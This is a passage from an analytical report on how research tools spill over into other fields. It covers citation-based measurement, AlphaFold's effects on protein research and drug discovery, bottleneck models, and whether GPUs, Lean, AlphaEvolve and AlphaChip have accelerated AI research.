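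Even when patents do cite earlier work, two economists could find largely different spillovers in the same patents if one counted citations on the front page and the other counted those in the text. The front page lists earlier work largely for legal reasons, and inventors may mention other sources in the text. In *Measuring the Economic Impact of Science with In-Text Patent Citations*, Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat (2018) found little overlap between the two. Only 24% of the academic articles cited on front pages also appeared in the text, and only 31% of those in the text appeared on the front page. The researchers think the text is the better guide to what inventors drew on.

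Nelson (2009), in *Measuring knowledge spillovers*, ran a similar check on a single research tool, recombinant DNA, which lets biologists join genetic material from different sources. He compared patents, licences and publications that built on it. Each type of record missed some uses and overrepresented others, and these errors were related to the age and location of the organisations.

For anyone concerned with risk, the largest gap in the published rates is harmful uses. Criminals don't patent their methods, and governments keep much of their weapons research secret. A count of patents or papers would have missed the propellers that a Leningrad shipyard cut on Toshiba's machines. The published rates therefore describe mostly legitimate spillovers, and the rate for harmful ones could be higher or lower. Fewer people look for harmful uses, which should make them rarer, but someone with a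 specific goal, like the Soviet buyers of those machines, may search much harder than a curious scientist.

Studies also undercount spillovers that take a long time to appear. Within ten years, only 20% of the NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had led to research cited in a patent. The figure was approaching 40% for grants from the early 1990s, so the lag seems to be shrinking, but it also varies a lot by subject. After about fifteen years, more than 60% of grants from the allergy and infectious disease institute had a link to a patent, compared with 20% of those from the mental health institute. The Kinect study followed researchers for only four years, so it would have missed any spillover that took as long as the cases in TRACES.

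Patent counts also give equal weight to trivial and important inventions. Fewer than 1% of the company patents in the NIH sample were associated with an approved drug. Risk assessors care mainly about rare spillovers with severe consequences, and an average over hundreds of thousands of mostly minor patents is a poor guide to those.

Even a perfectly accurate average would not identify which tool will matter in which field. An assessor who knew for certain that half of a new tool's effects would fall outside its own field would have good reason to look further afield, but the Department of Energy study alone had more than 10,000 patent classes to search. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025), in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, want future evaluations of the small-business grants to examine "what gets invented" as well as who does the inventing, but those evaluations would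 provide that information only after the fact.

Azoulay and colleagues found that their estimates barely moved when they adjusted for differences between research areas, which they suggest may mean the NIH can't tell which areas have the most potential when it awards the money. They also looked at 8,704 funded grants near the cutoff and found no detectable relationship between a grant's priority and the number of patents that later drew on it. Reviewers are not simply guessing, since Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that better scores went with better results across the full range of funded grants. But predicting how productive a project will be is a different problem from predicting which other field will benefit, and attempts to do the latter from patent networks need to be tested separately.

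## What did AlphaFold unlock, and where did its effect stop?

AlphaFold 2, a program Google DeepMind released in 2021 to predict the shapes of proteins, led biologists to study proteins that few people had worked on. But it had no measurable effect on early drug research in its first three years, even though people had been most excited about its use in drug discovery. Economists can study its effects unusually closely because it arrived suddenly, surprised people in the field and does only one job.

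### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA, which is now cheap to sequence, but finding the shape is much harder. Most laboratories grow the protein into crystals, fire X-rays at them and infer its shape from the pattern the X-rays make. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Fifty years of this work produced about 130,000 distinct structures, while public databases contain hundreds of millions of protein sequences.

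A computer can't try every shape a protein could take. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. At 10^13 shapes a second, trying them all would take 10^34 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. AlphaFold 2 avoids this search by comparing the sequences of related proteins from many organisms. Statistical patterns in those sequences indicate which amino acids probably end up close together, which rules out most shapes. The program therefore works well even on proteins that don't resemble any solved one.

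Biologists already had a good test of AlphaFold's direct task, predicting protein structures. Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked teams to predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. They treat a prediction that scores 90 as being as accurate as an experimental result. Up to 2016, winning teams rarely averaged above 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. Biologists could use the scores to judge how far to trust a prediction, but not to tell which research would benefit from it.

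In July 2021 Google DeepMind published AlphaFold's code and 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later its free database covered more than 200 million proteins. Solving that many structures by experiment, at $100,000 each, would have cost $20 trillion. The company and its partner, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, left out viral proteins for safety reasons, so they had given some thought to misuse before the release.

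### Experiments continued, with better templates

Laboratories deposited new experimental structures at nearly the same rate after AlphaFold 2's release, although its predictions might have been expected to replace some experiments. Hill and Stein found this by examining 61,638 structures deposited in the main public archive between 2017 and early 2024. Laboratories were also doing more than finishing old projects, since more than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of that period relied on data collected after the predictions came out.

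Structural biologists may simply prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, but AlphaFold's predictions also have limits. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predictions with experimental structures and estimated that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold 2 placed with very high confidence were in meaningfully wrong positions. The program also typically predicts a protein's default shape, while an experimenter may want its shape when a drug is attached. Berkeley Lab, which took part in the comparison, describes the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" that still need experiments to confirm the details.

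AlphaFold 2 changed how laboratories determine protein structures by experiment. The easiest way to turn an X-ray pattern into a structure is molecular replacement, which uses a similar protein's structure as a template. This method was much less useful for proteins with no solved relatives, but researchers soon realised that a predicted structure could serve as the template. Before AlphaFold 2's release, just under 50% of X-ray structures of proteins with no similar solved sequence had relied on molecular replacement. Using predicted structures as templates then raised that share by 21 percentage points.

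Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, use these two tools to make a more general point about how a tool's benefit changes as a project moves away from existing knowledge. They measure the benefit by dividing the project's chance of success with the tool by its chance without it. This ratio is highest for familiar proteins when the tool is molecular replacement with experimental templates, but seems to be highest for unfamiliar ones when it is AlphaFold 2.

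Suppose a prediction raises the chance of success from 80% to 88% for a familiar protein and from 10% to 30% for an unfamiliar one. The familiar protein is still the safer choice, but its chance of success has risen by only a tenth while the other's has tripled, so some laboratories will switch to the unfamiliar one. An average accuracy score wouldn't show this, because two tools with the same average can differ in whether they lead researchers toward familiar proteins or unfamiliar ones.

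Evidence suggests that some laboratories did switch. The share of structure projects aimed at novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped at about the time of the release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that laboratories reopening after the pandemic contributed. But the change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold 2 and in proteins for which it gives confident predictions, which a general reopening wouldn't explain very well.

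### Did other biologists follow?

If AlphaFold had effects beyond structural biology, they would show up in research by people who use protein structures but don't solve them. The biochemist Andrea Pauli, for example, had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no previously known role in reproduction. Pauli's team then proposed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and confirmed this with experiments.

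To find out how typical this was, Hill and Stein used a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control create groups they can compare. Of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a curated database, about 8% already had an experimental structure when the predictions came out. The predictions added little information about those proteins but a lot about the others. If AlphaFold 2 made a difference, research on the proteins without experimental structures should have grown faster than research on those with them after 2021, but not before.

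They counted papers from 2017 to 2024, leaving out those that reported structures. Solved proteins had started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates rather than numbers of papers:

relative change = (unsolved after ÷ unsolved before) ÷ (solved after ÷ solved before) − 1

Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold's release, research on proteins with unsolved structures rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on those with solved structures, depending on how they counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the rise had reached 35 to 40%. Research on both kinds of protein had followed similar trends before the release. Papers on what proteins do increased first, and papers on disease and on how proteins interact followed from about 2023.

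These percentages measure a shift toward unsolved proteins relative to solved ones and don't show that biologists produced more research overall. If papers on unsolved proteins rose by 10% and papers on solved ones fell by 10%, the relative rise would be 22% (1.1 ÷ 0.9 − 1), even if the total number of papers stayed the same. The estimate also depends on what counts as solved. When Hill and Stein counted a protein as solved if another protein at least 30% similar to it had a known structure, the rise shrank to between 7 and 17%.

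They also checked whether something else that happened around 2021 could explain the result. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins were citing AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, which suggests AlphaFold was a cause. But only about 2% of the protein papers cited it. Even if none of those papers would have existed without AlphaFold, they would account for only a small part of the 16 to 25% rise. Many people may have used the predictions without citing them, as Hill and Stein suggest, or drawn on work that used them. If not, something else contributed to the rise.

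Another test used the fact that Google DeepMind made no predictions for chains of fewer than 15 amino acids. Among very short unsolved proteins, research grew much faster on those just long enough to get a prediction. The plausible range for the relative increase in 2024 was twofold to 200-fold, so the test supports the direction of the effect but barely narrows down its size.

Sun and colleagues found a similar shift using a different comparison. Among papers that use structural information, they measured the share that concerned genes whose proteins had no experimental structure. By 2025 that share was about five percentage points higher than they would have expected from papers that don't use structures. They used a language model to sort the papers, which will have introduced some errors, but it is reassuring that two quite different methods gave similar results.

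### The missing effect on drugs

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein, so an early step in finding one is to test which molecules bind to a chosen protein. Hill and Stein examined a public database of more than 24 million such test results and found no significant shift towards proteins with newly predicted structures. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave many of their tests unpublished, so there could have been a moderate shift that nobody outside the companies can see.

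An NIH programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. This counts against one possible explanation, that structural biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins that matter for drugs.

Hill and Stein think it more likely that a structure alone isn't enough to start developing a drug. They give the example of saquinavir, the first of a class of HIV drugs. Researchers had shown that the virus couldn't replicate without a particular enzyme before anyone solved the enzyme's structure in 1989. Chemists then designed molecules to fit the enzyme, and regulators approved saquinavir in 1995. For many of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold 2 revealed, nobody has yet found a connection to a disease. The rise in disease papers suggests that researchers have begun some of this work, though Hill and Stein call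 their explanation speculative.

### Why adopters look more productive

A study from the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, is more favourable to AlphaFold 2. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) analysed 5 million academic papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab states that it kept control of the methods, research and editorial decisions, and that nobody at Google DeepMind did any of the analysis.

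The two researchers counted scientists as adopters if citations indicated that their work built on AlphaFold 2. They matched adopters with other structural biologists who had similar earlier records. Adopters submitted experimental structures at a 45 to 49% higher rate than these peers. The table gives other results relative to ordinary structural biology.

| | Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 | Researchers | Laboratories |
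|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | Not applicable | +2.5% | +5.1% |
| Citations received | +28.9% | +8.1% | +10.4% |
| Disease-related research | No clear difference | +9.3% | +5.0% |
| Citations in clinical articles | About twice as likely | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Citations in patents | +36.8% | +22.6% | +34.2% |

The applied results are mixed. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers and laboratories that adopted it saw no such gain. Patents cited AlphaFold-related work more often at all three levels (papers, researchers and laboratories), but Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found increases of similar size for other prominent methods in structural biology. Patents that drew on AlphaFold-related papers were cited more by later patents, but there was no clear effect for researchers or laboratories.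 Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaFold*, the developer's own account, that the tool has "accelerated the pace of science". The small increases in publications support that claim only weakly, although the number of papers is a crude measure of progress.

Adopters deposited almost 50% more structures, yet Hill and Stein saw no change in the field. Both can be true if adopters are a minority. Suppose 100 laboratories each deposit ten structures a year, and 15 of them adopt AlphaFold 2 and increase their output by 47%. The total rises from 1,000 to about 1,070. A 7% increase is easy to miss in a series that fluctuates anyway, and Hill and Stein say the later rate may be slightly higher. Adopters would then deposit about 21% of all structures. Sun and colleagues found a similar share in 2024, when 20.5% of new structures came with papers citing AlphaFold 2.

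This calculation assumes that AlphaFold 2 caused the whole difference, which is unlikely. Hill and Stein cite a study by the economist Zhuo Yu, who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. A laboratory that is about to solve many new structures also has more reason to use and cite the program. As with the Kinect newcomers, matching on past records can't fully correct for this, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that they measured associations, not strict causes.

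Hill and Stein's method has the opposite weakness. If AlphaFold 2 helped research on solved and unsolved proteins equally, the help would cancel out of their comparison, just as the effect of a tool that both groups can use cancels out of an uplift study. I would trust their estimate more on whether AlphaFold 2 redirected research, but I wouldn't trust either study very far on how much extra research it produced.

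The clinical results are compatible with the lack of an effect on drugs because they measure something different. A clinical article that cites an AlphaFold-related paper may concern a protein whose structure researchers solved decades ago. Hill and Stein asked only whether drug tests had shifted towards proteins with newly available structures.

Most of the direct spillover also stayed in fields fairly close to structural biology. More than half of the papers that cite AlphaFold 2 directly are in biochemistry. Among papers that build on those, biochemistry's share falls to 30%, about the same as medicine's. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares 692 leading structural biologists who had used AlphaFold with 2,822 who hadn't. It estimates that AlphaFold increased collaboration with computer scientists by just 0.48% and had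 no measurable effect on collaboration with other disciplines.

AlphaFold spread differently from the machine tools that travelled with the mechanics who knew how to use them, and from the Kinect, whose new users also gained many new co-authors. A biologist can download a predicted structure without meeting a computer scientist. Someone looking for spillovers by tracking collaborations would therefore have missed most of AlphaFold's influence.

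### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

If a research process has five steps that take a year each, a tool that makes one step instant cuts the process from five years to four. A team that works on one project after another can then complete 25% more of them in the same time. No tool for that step alone can do better, because the other four steps still take four years.

Now suppose nobody could do one of the steps at all. The process would then produce nothing, however good people were at the other four. A tool that makes the missing step possible lets people complete the process, even if that step still takes a year. The same tool, with the same test score, could save one group a fifth of its time and let another group reach a result it otherwise could not.

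Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns this idea into a model. He argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. He combines the output of each task, r, into an overall rate of progress, R:

R = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

θ sets how severe the bottlenecks are. If θ is 1, the formula gives an ordinary average, and excellent work on one task can make up for poor work on another. If θ is −1, it gives a harmonic mean, which the weakest tasks dominate. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and one of them improves without limit. The ordinary average also rises without limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2. Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields that put θ at about −1 in the median field.

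In his model, a laboratory can also move its money to other tasks. With θ at −1, if tasks that take up a share s of the budget become free and unlimited, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s)². If one of five steps takes a fifth of the budget, that factor is 1/0.8², or about 1.56. The laboratory gains a factor of 1.25 because the step no longer slows it down, and another 1.25 from spending the savings on the other four steps.

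Jones cites AlphaFold as an example of a huge improvement in a narrow set of tasks that doesn't by itself do much to speed up the wider problem of drug design. Hill and Stein's results fit this well. Protein structures seem to have been a bottleneck for some basic research, which shifted when they became free. In drug discovery, researchers still had to work out a protein's role in disease.

But Jones assumes that people can already do every task, even if slowly. His limits on how much a tool can help don't apply when a step was previously impossible. He notes that when θ is zero or less, zero output on any one task means zero output overall. A risk assessor should worry most about previously impossible steps, because a tool that supplies the only missing step could matter far more than one that saves an already capable group some time.

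AlphaFold 2 made it cheaper to get the structure of a single protein, and it made a survey of all human proteins feasible. Before it, a laboratory that badly wanted one structure could often pay for the experiments, but nobody could pay for thousands on the chance that a few would prove interesting.

How much a tool appears to achieve also depends on which tools came before it. In the five-year process, making one step instant cuts the time to four years and increases the rate of completed projects by 25%. Making a second step instant cuts the time to three years and increases the rate by another 33%. When only two steps remain, removing one doubles the rate. The tools may be equally good, but the last one to arrive appears to achieve the most. If someone finds a quick way to establish which proteins matter in disease, drug developers may have a new use for structures that have been in AlphaFold's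 database for years. An assessor who looked at AlphaFold 2 in 2024 would have missed that effect, and one who looked at the later tool might credit it with all of the gain.

Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, offers two reasons why his study with Ampudia Vicente found no large boost in applied work. Five years may be too short, and AlphaFold 2 does only a small part of what drug discovery or protein design requires. The first is plausible, since the lags in the TRACES cases lasted decades. If the second is correct, waiting won't help much unless other tools or ordinary laboratory work fill in the remaining steps. Richardson expects larger effects from more flexible tools and from software that connects them to the rest of a laboratory's work. This is one reason AI agents that can operate such tools matter.

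Economists disagree about how long bottlenecks will hold AI back. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several recent models. In some, the slowest tasks keep restraining growth even after AI has automated much of research. In another, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

### Tools that build on structure prediction

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Protein designers often want to do the reverse and find a sequence that will fold into a shape they have chosen. Their aims include better vaccines, enzymes for chemical manufacturing and proteins that break down waste.

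Structure prediction gives designers a way to check a proposed protein. Hill and Stein explain that researchers can run AlphaFold on a new chain of amino acids to see its likely structure, or use the predicted structure of an existing protein to decide which parts to change. Getting this information would otherwise require a slow and expensive experiment.

AlphaFold 2 also inspired new algorithms, including some that design proteins not found in nature, according to *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, a 2024 Quanta Magazine article. The developers of AlphaFold 3 reportedly trained it partly on structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted, according to *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025). AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2024, can model proteins together with other molecules, such as DNA and RNA.

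Experimenters spent fifty years solving about 130,000 distinct protein structures. Google DeepMind used them to train AlphaFold, which predicted more than 200 million, and developers then used some of those predictions to train later programs. Each stage produced more data for the next, much as nineteenth-century machinists used one generation of machine tools to make another. Errors can also carry over, so some researchers try to correct biases in AlphaFold's database before using it to train design tools.

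The published measurements capture very little of this. Hill and Stein mention protein design but focus on natural proteins and drugs. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson would count a design paper that cited AlphaFold 2, but they don't report design separately. The omission matters for risk assessment because some assessors now rate biological AI tools for misuse, and design tools can propose new proteins rather than only predict the structures of existing ones.

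## Have tools for games, proofs and chip design sped up AI itself?

Graphics chips, designed mainly for video games, made modern AI practical. Three newer tools, which check proofs, search for algorithms and lay out chips, have had small or unmeasured effects on the pace of AI research. They still matter because a tool that improves AI can help build its own successor, as machine tools did, and small gains could then compound.

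### Graphics chips and the hardware lottery

A video game has to calculate the colours of millions of pixels dozens of times a second. The calculation for one pixel rarely depends on the result for another, so a graphics chip contains many simple units that do the same arithmetic on different data at once. Neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, also repeat the same arithmetic on different data. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of adjustable weights, and a chip can compute the entries in the result at the same time. This is another example of Rosenberg's convergence, since games and neural networks have little in common except their arithmetic.

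A few researchers noticed that graphics cards suited neural networks years before this became important. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network on a graphics card in 2004, and in 2005 Dave Steinkraus, Patrice Simard and Ian Buck reported that a card made training about three times faster. Programmers then had to write their calculations as if they were instructions for drawing pictures. Nvidia removed that obstacle in 2007 by releasing CUDA, a system for programming its graphics chips to do general calculations. By 2009 a Stanford group was reporting speed-ups of up to 70 times over an ordinary processor.

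In 2012 a Google team trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines without graphics chips. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues could train a network of that size in a couple of days on three machines with graphics chips. Also in 2012, AlexNet, a network trained on two gaming graphics cards, won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled pictures, so graphics chips alone were not enough.

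In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks looked like a poor idea for decades because researchers, who had worked out the main method for training them by the 1980s, had no computers that suited it. Hooker warns that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue ideas that don't fit them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives a current example. Chips tuned for transformers, the design behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion models, which might prove better in the long run.

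It is hard to test how much hardware steers research, because abandoned ideas leave few traces. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also direct the design of hardware, for instance by writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available. Google began using its own chips for neural networks in 2015, and Nvidia later added special circuits for matrix multiplication to its products. Hardware for neural networks, at first a spillover from gaming, became an industry in its own right. Without gamers to pay for the early chips, somebody would probably have built such hardware eventually, but nobody can say how much later.

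### Lean, from checking proofs to training models

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 to verify software and mathematics. It is both a programming language and a proof assistant (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the ones before.

According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this eases a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result. In 2020 Peter Scholze, who had small doubts about one of his own proofs, challenged Lean's users to check it. Johan Commelin and a team verified the proof with only minor corrections. De Moura notes that they also simplified it without fully understanding it.

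Programs such as Lean, which check proofs mechanically, are also very useful for training AI. A model can write thousands of attempted proofs, Lean can reject the faulty ones, and developers can train the model on the rest without paying a mathematician to mark them. Google DeepMind largely used this method to train AlphaProof, part of a system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

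People close to Lean anticipated this in 2019, when a group that included de Moura proposed a challenge to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean. Lean was six years old by then. The people who made the connection worked on proof checking or machine learning, so the two fields were much closer than in the example of stars and sharks.

Lean now plays a substantial role in AI mathematics. The startup Axiom has a prover that translates a problem into Lean and develops a proof while a separate checker verifies each step. In some cases it has solved an open research problem on its own in roughly 24 hours, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate, at a total computing cost of about $2,000 (The Next Web, *OpenAI says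 its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*). On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% of them came with computer-checkable proof code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) on the Xena Project, a blog about Lean.

That is about 325 manuscripts with such code and almost 400 without it, so Lean can't account for all of the model's success. Some AI math systems depend far more than others on Lean's mathematical library, which de Moura describes as "The dataset every AI math system trains on". The OpenAI and Google DeepMind models that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Lean also can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one the mathematician meant to prove, so a person still has to read the statement.

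None of this measures how much Lean has sped up AI research. Lean has helped make models better at mathematics, which may help them with other kinds of reasoning. But developers can use the same training method without Lean wherever a program can check the answers, for example by rewarding a model when its code passes a set of tests.

### AlphaEvolve and the savings inside Google

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines a language model with an automatic evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. The language model alters some of the better ones, and the evaluator, which the user usually supplies, scores the results. The best programs go into the next round. The combination achieves what neither part could alone, because the evaluator can't invent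 anything and the language model often makes mistakes.

Nobody outside Google DeepMind had to discover that AlphaEvolve could help with AI. The company applied it to its own data centres, chips and training code from the start, and reported these gains in the 2025 announcement:

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain in that part | Gain in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Not given separately | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity recovered, on average |
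| A matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini, Google's main AI model | 23% faster | 1% less training time |
| Code for the attention step in transformers | Up to 32.5% faster | Not given |

The savings are worth a lot of money but add little to the speed of AI research. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), and 0.7% of that would be about $1.4 billion.

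AlphaEvolve made one routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The routine then took 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its former time, a saving of 19%, so it had taken up only about 5% of the training run (0.01 ÷ 0.19). Even if AlphaEvolve had made the routine instant, training would have been only about 5% shorter. The gain does feed back, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, but ten successive savings of 1% would still shorten training by less than 10%.

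Other groups have built similar systems. In January 2026, for example, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls it "somewhat of a puzzle" that such systems haven't sped up overall progress more.

Part of the answer may be that somebody has to turn a research question into a score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Much AI research also consists of coming up with ideas that no existing score would suggest. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent AI agents could come up with a training technique as good as one from a human-written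 paper they had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how agents would do on others.

### Why a better algorithm may not run faster

AlphaEvolve's 23% gain came from a better way of dividing large matrices into pieces that suit Google's chips. The amount of arithmetic stayed the same. Mathematicians who study matrix multiplication usually ask instead how that amount grows as the matrices get larger.

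The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later work reduced it to about 2.37. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The result is one of the most important in theoretical computer science, but it may not make real programs faster.

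The exponent describes how the number of steps grows for very large matrices, and leaves out any constant multiplier. Suppose, for illustration, that a new method takes 10⁹ × n^2.25 steps. It takes fewer than n³ steps only when n^0.75 exceeds 10⁹, so n must exceed 10¹². A matrix of that size has 10²⁴ entries, far more than any computer could hold. Language models mostly use matrices with thousands or tens of thousands of rows.

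Hardware is another obstacle. AI chips have circuits for the ordinary method, and moving numbers in and out of memory can take longer than multiplying them. A method that needs less arithmetic but moves data in more complicated ways may therefore run more slowly, as Hooker's argument would predict. Engineers could one day find a practical version of the new method or design chips to suit it. Until then, an assessor who cares about the speed of AI development should pay more attention to the modest gain in Google's training code.

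### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip's makers designed it to lay out chips, including the ones Google uses for AI, so they intended it to help AI from the beginning. The disagreement is about whether it works better than earlier methods.

A chip contains large components called macros, most of them blocks of memory, and huge numbers of tiny logic cells. Engineers try to place them so that the wires are short and don't crowd together. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, which here means that it places the macros one at a time and learns from a score for the finished layout. The original paper, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), compares AlphaChip with two existing computer methods and with layouts that a production team had refined over several weeks. It reports that AlphaChip could match or beat the human layouts in under six hours. *Nature* published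 a later version of the paper in 2021.

Simulated annealing, one of the older methods, dates from 1983. The program makes a random change to a layout and keeps it if the score improves. To avoid getting stuck with a mediocre layout, it also accepts many changes that make the score worse at first, then fewer as it goes on. Chip-design researchers at the University of California, San Diego reported in 2023 that a well-tuned version generally did better than Google's system.

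Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not first trained the system on other chips, as Google does, and had used much less computing power than the original work. Google had by then released a pre-trained version, which the San Diego group tested in a revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). The group also improved the annealing program, partly with a technique from 1994. On a design with 532 macros, annealing still produced shorter wires and a better score than Google's system, in a fraction of the time.

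The revised test answers the objection about pre-training fairly well, at least for designs that outsiders can obtain. But it doesn't show that AlphaChip is useless to Google, which says it has used AlphaChip on several generations of its AI chips, with wires about 3 to 6% shorter than in its human experts' layouts. AlphaChip could beat those experts and still lose to well-tuned annealing, a forty-year-old method. Google might then have got the same benefit from annealing, and AlphaChip's own contribution to AI would be close to zero. No published estimate connects the shorter wires to faster AI progress.

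### Why Google's two accounts differ

If such tools were greatly speeding up AI, Google would be one of the most likely places to see it, because it develops AlphaEvolve and AlphaChip and uses general-purpose AI heavily. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024. AI agents and engineers also completed one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier.

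Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. The News International reports that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

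By contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he credited it with better models and a faster launch schedule, but did not claim that the process runs on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

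The two accounts can both be true. AI could be contributing a lot to progress without making it faster than before, if the remaining problems have become harder and progress would otherwise have slowed. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after three more models had come out, though a month or two is a short time for the underlying pace to change much.

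Both accounts also come from people with a stake in the answer. A finding of rapid acceleration could bring Google closer to its own thresholds for AI that does AI research, but investors may want to hear that acceleration is coming. In *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*, Efrati quotes the laboratory's strategy chief calling self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis". The October finding deserves somewhat more weight because it was about the overall pace of research and drew on internal measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no comparable estimate.

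Google's finding may not hold for other companies. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that its models' capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic also had a strong incentive to give its more productive researchers more computing power. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents are speeding up its research, but it expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the number of experiments.

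These estimates mostly concern general-purpose models that write code and run experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula that gives a rough idea of how much a narrow tool could add:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Doubling both labour and computing doubles the rate, while doubling labour alone raises it by about 46%. If AlphaEvolve's better scheduling gives Google's researchers 0.7% more computing, the rate rises by about 0.3%. No existing index of AI capability is precise enough to detect such a small change.

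## What do frontier AI evaluations test, and what do they leave out?

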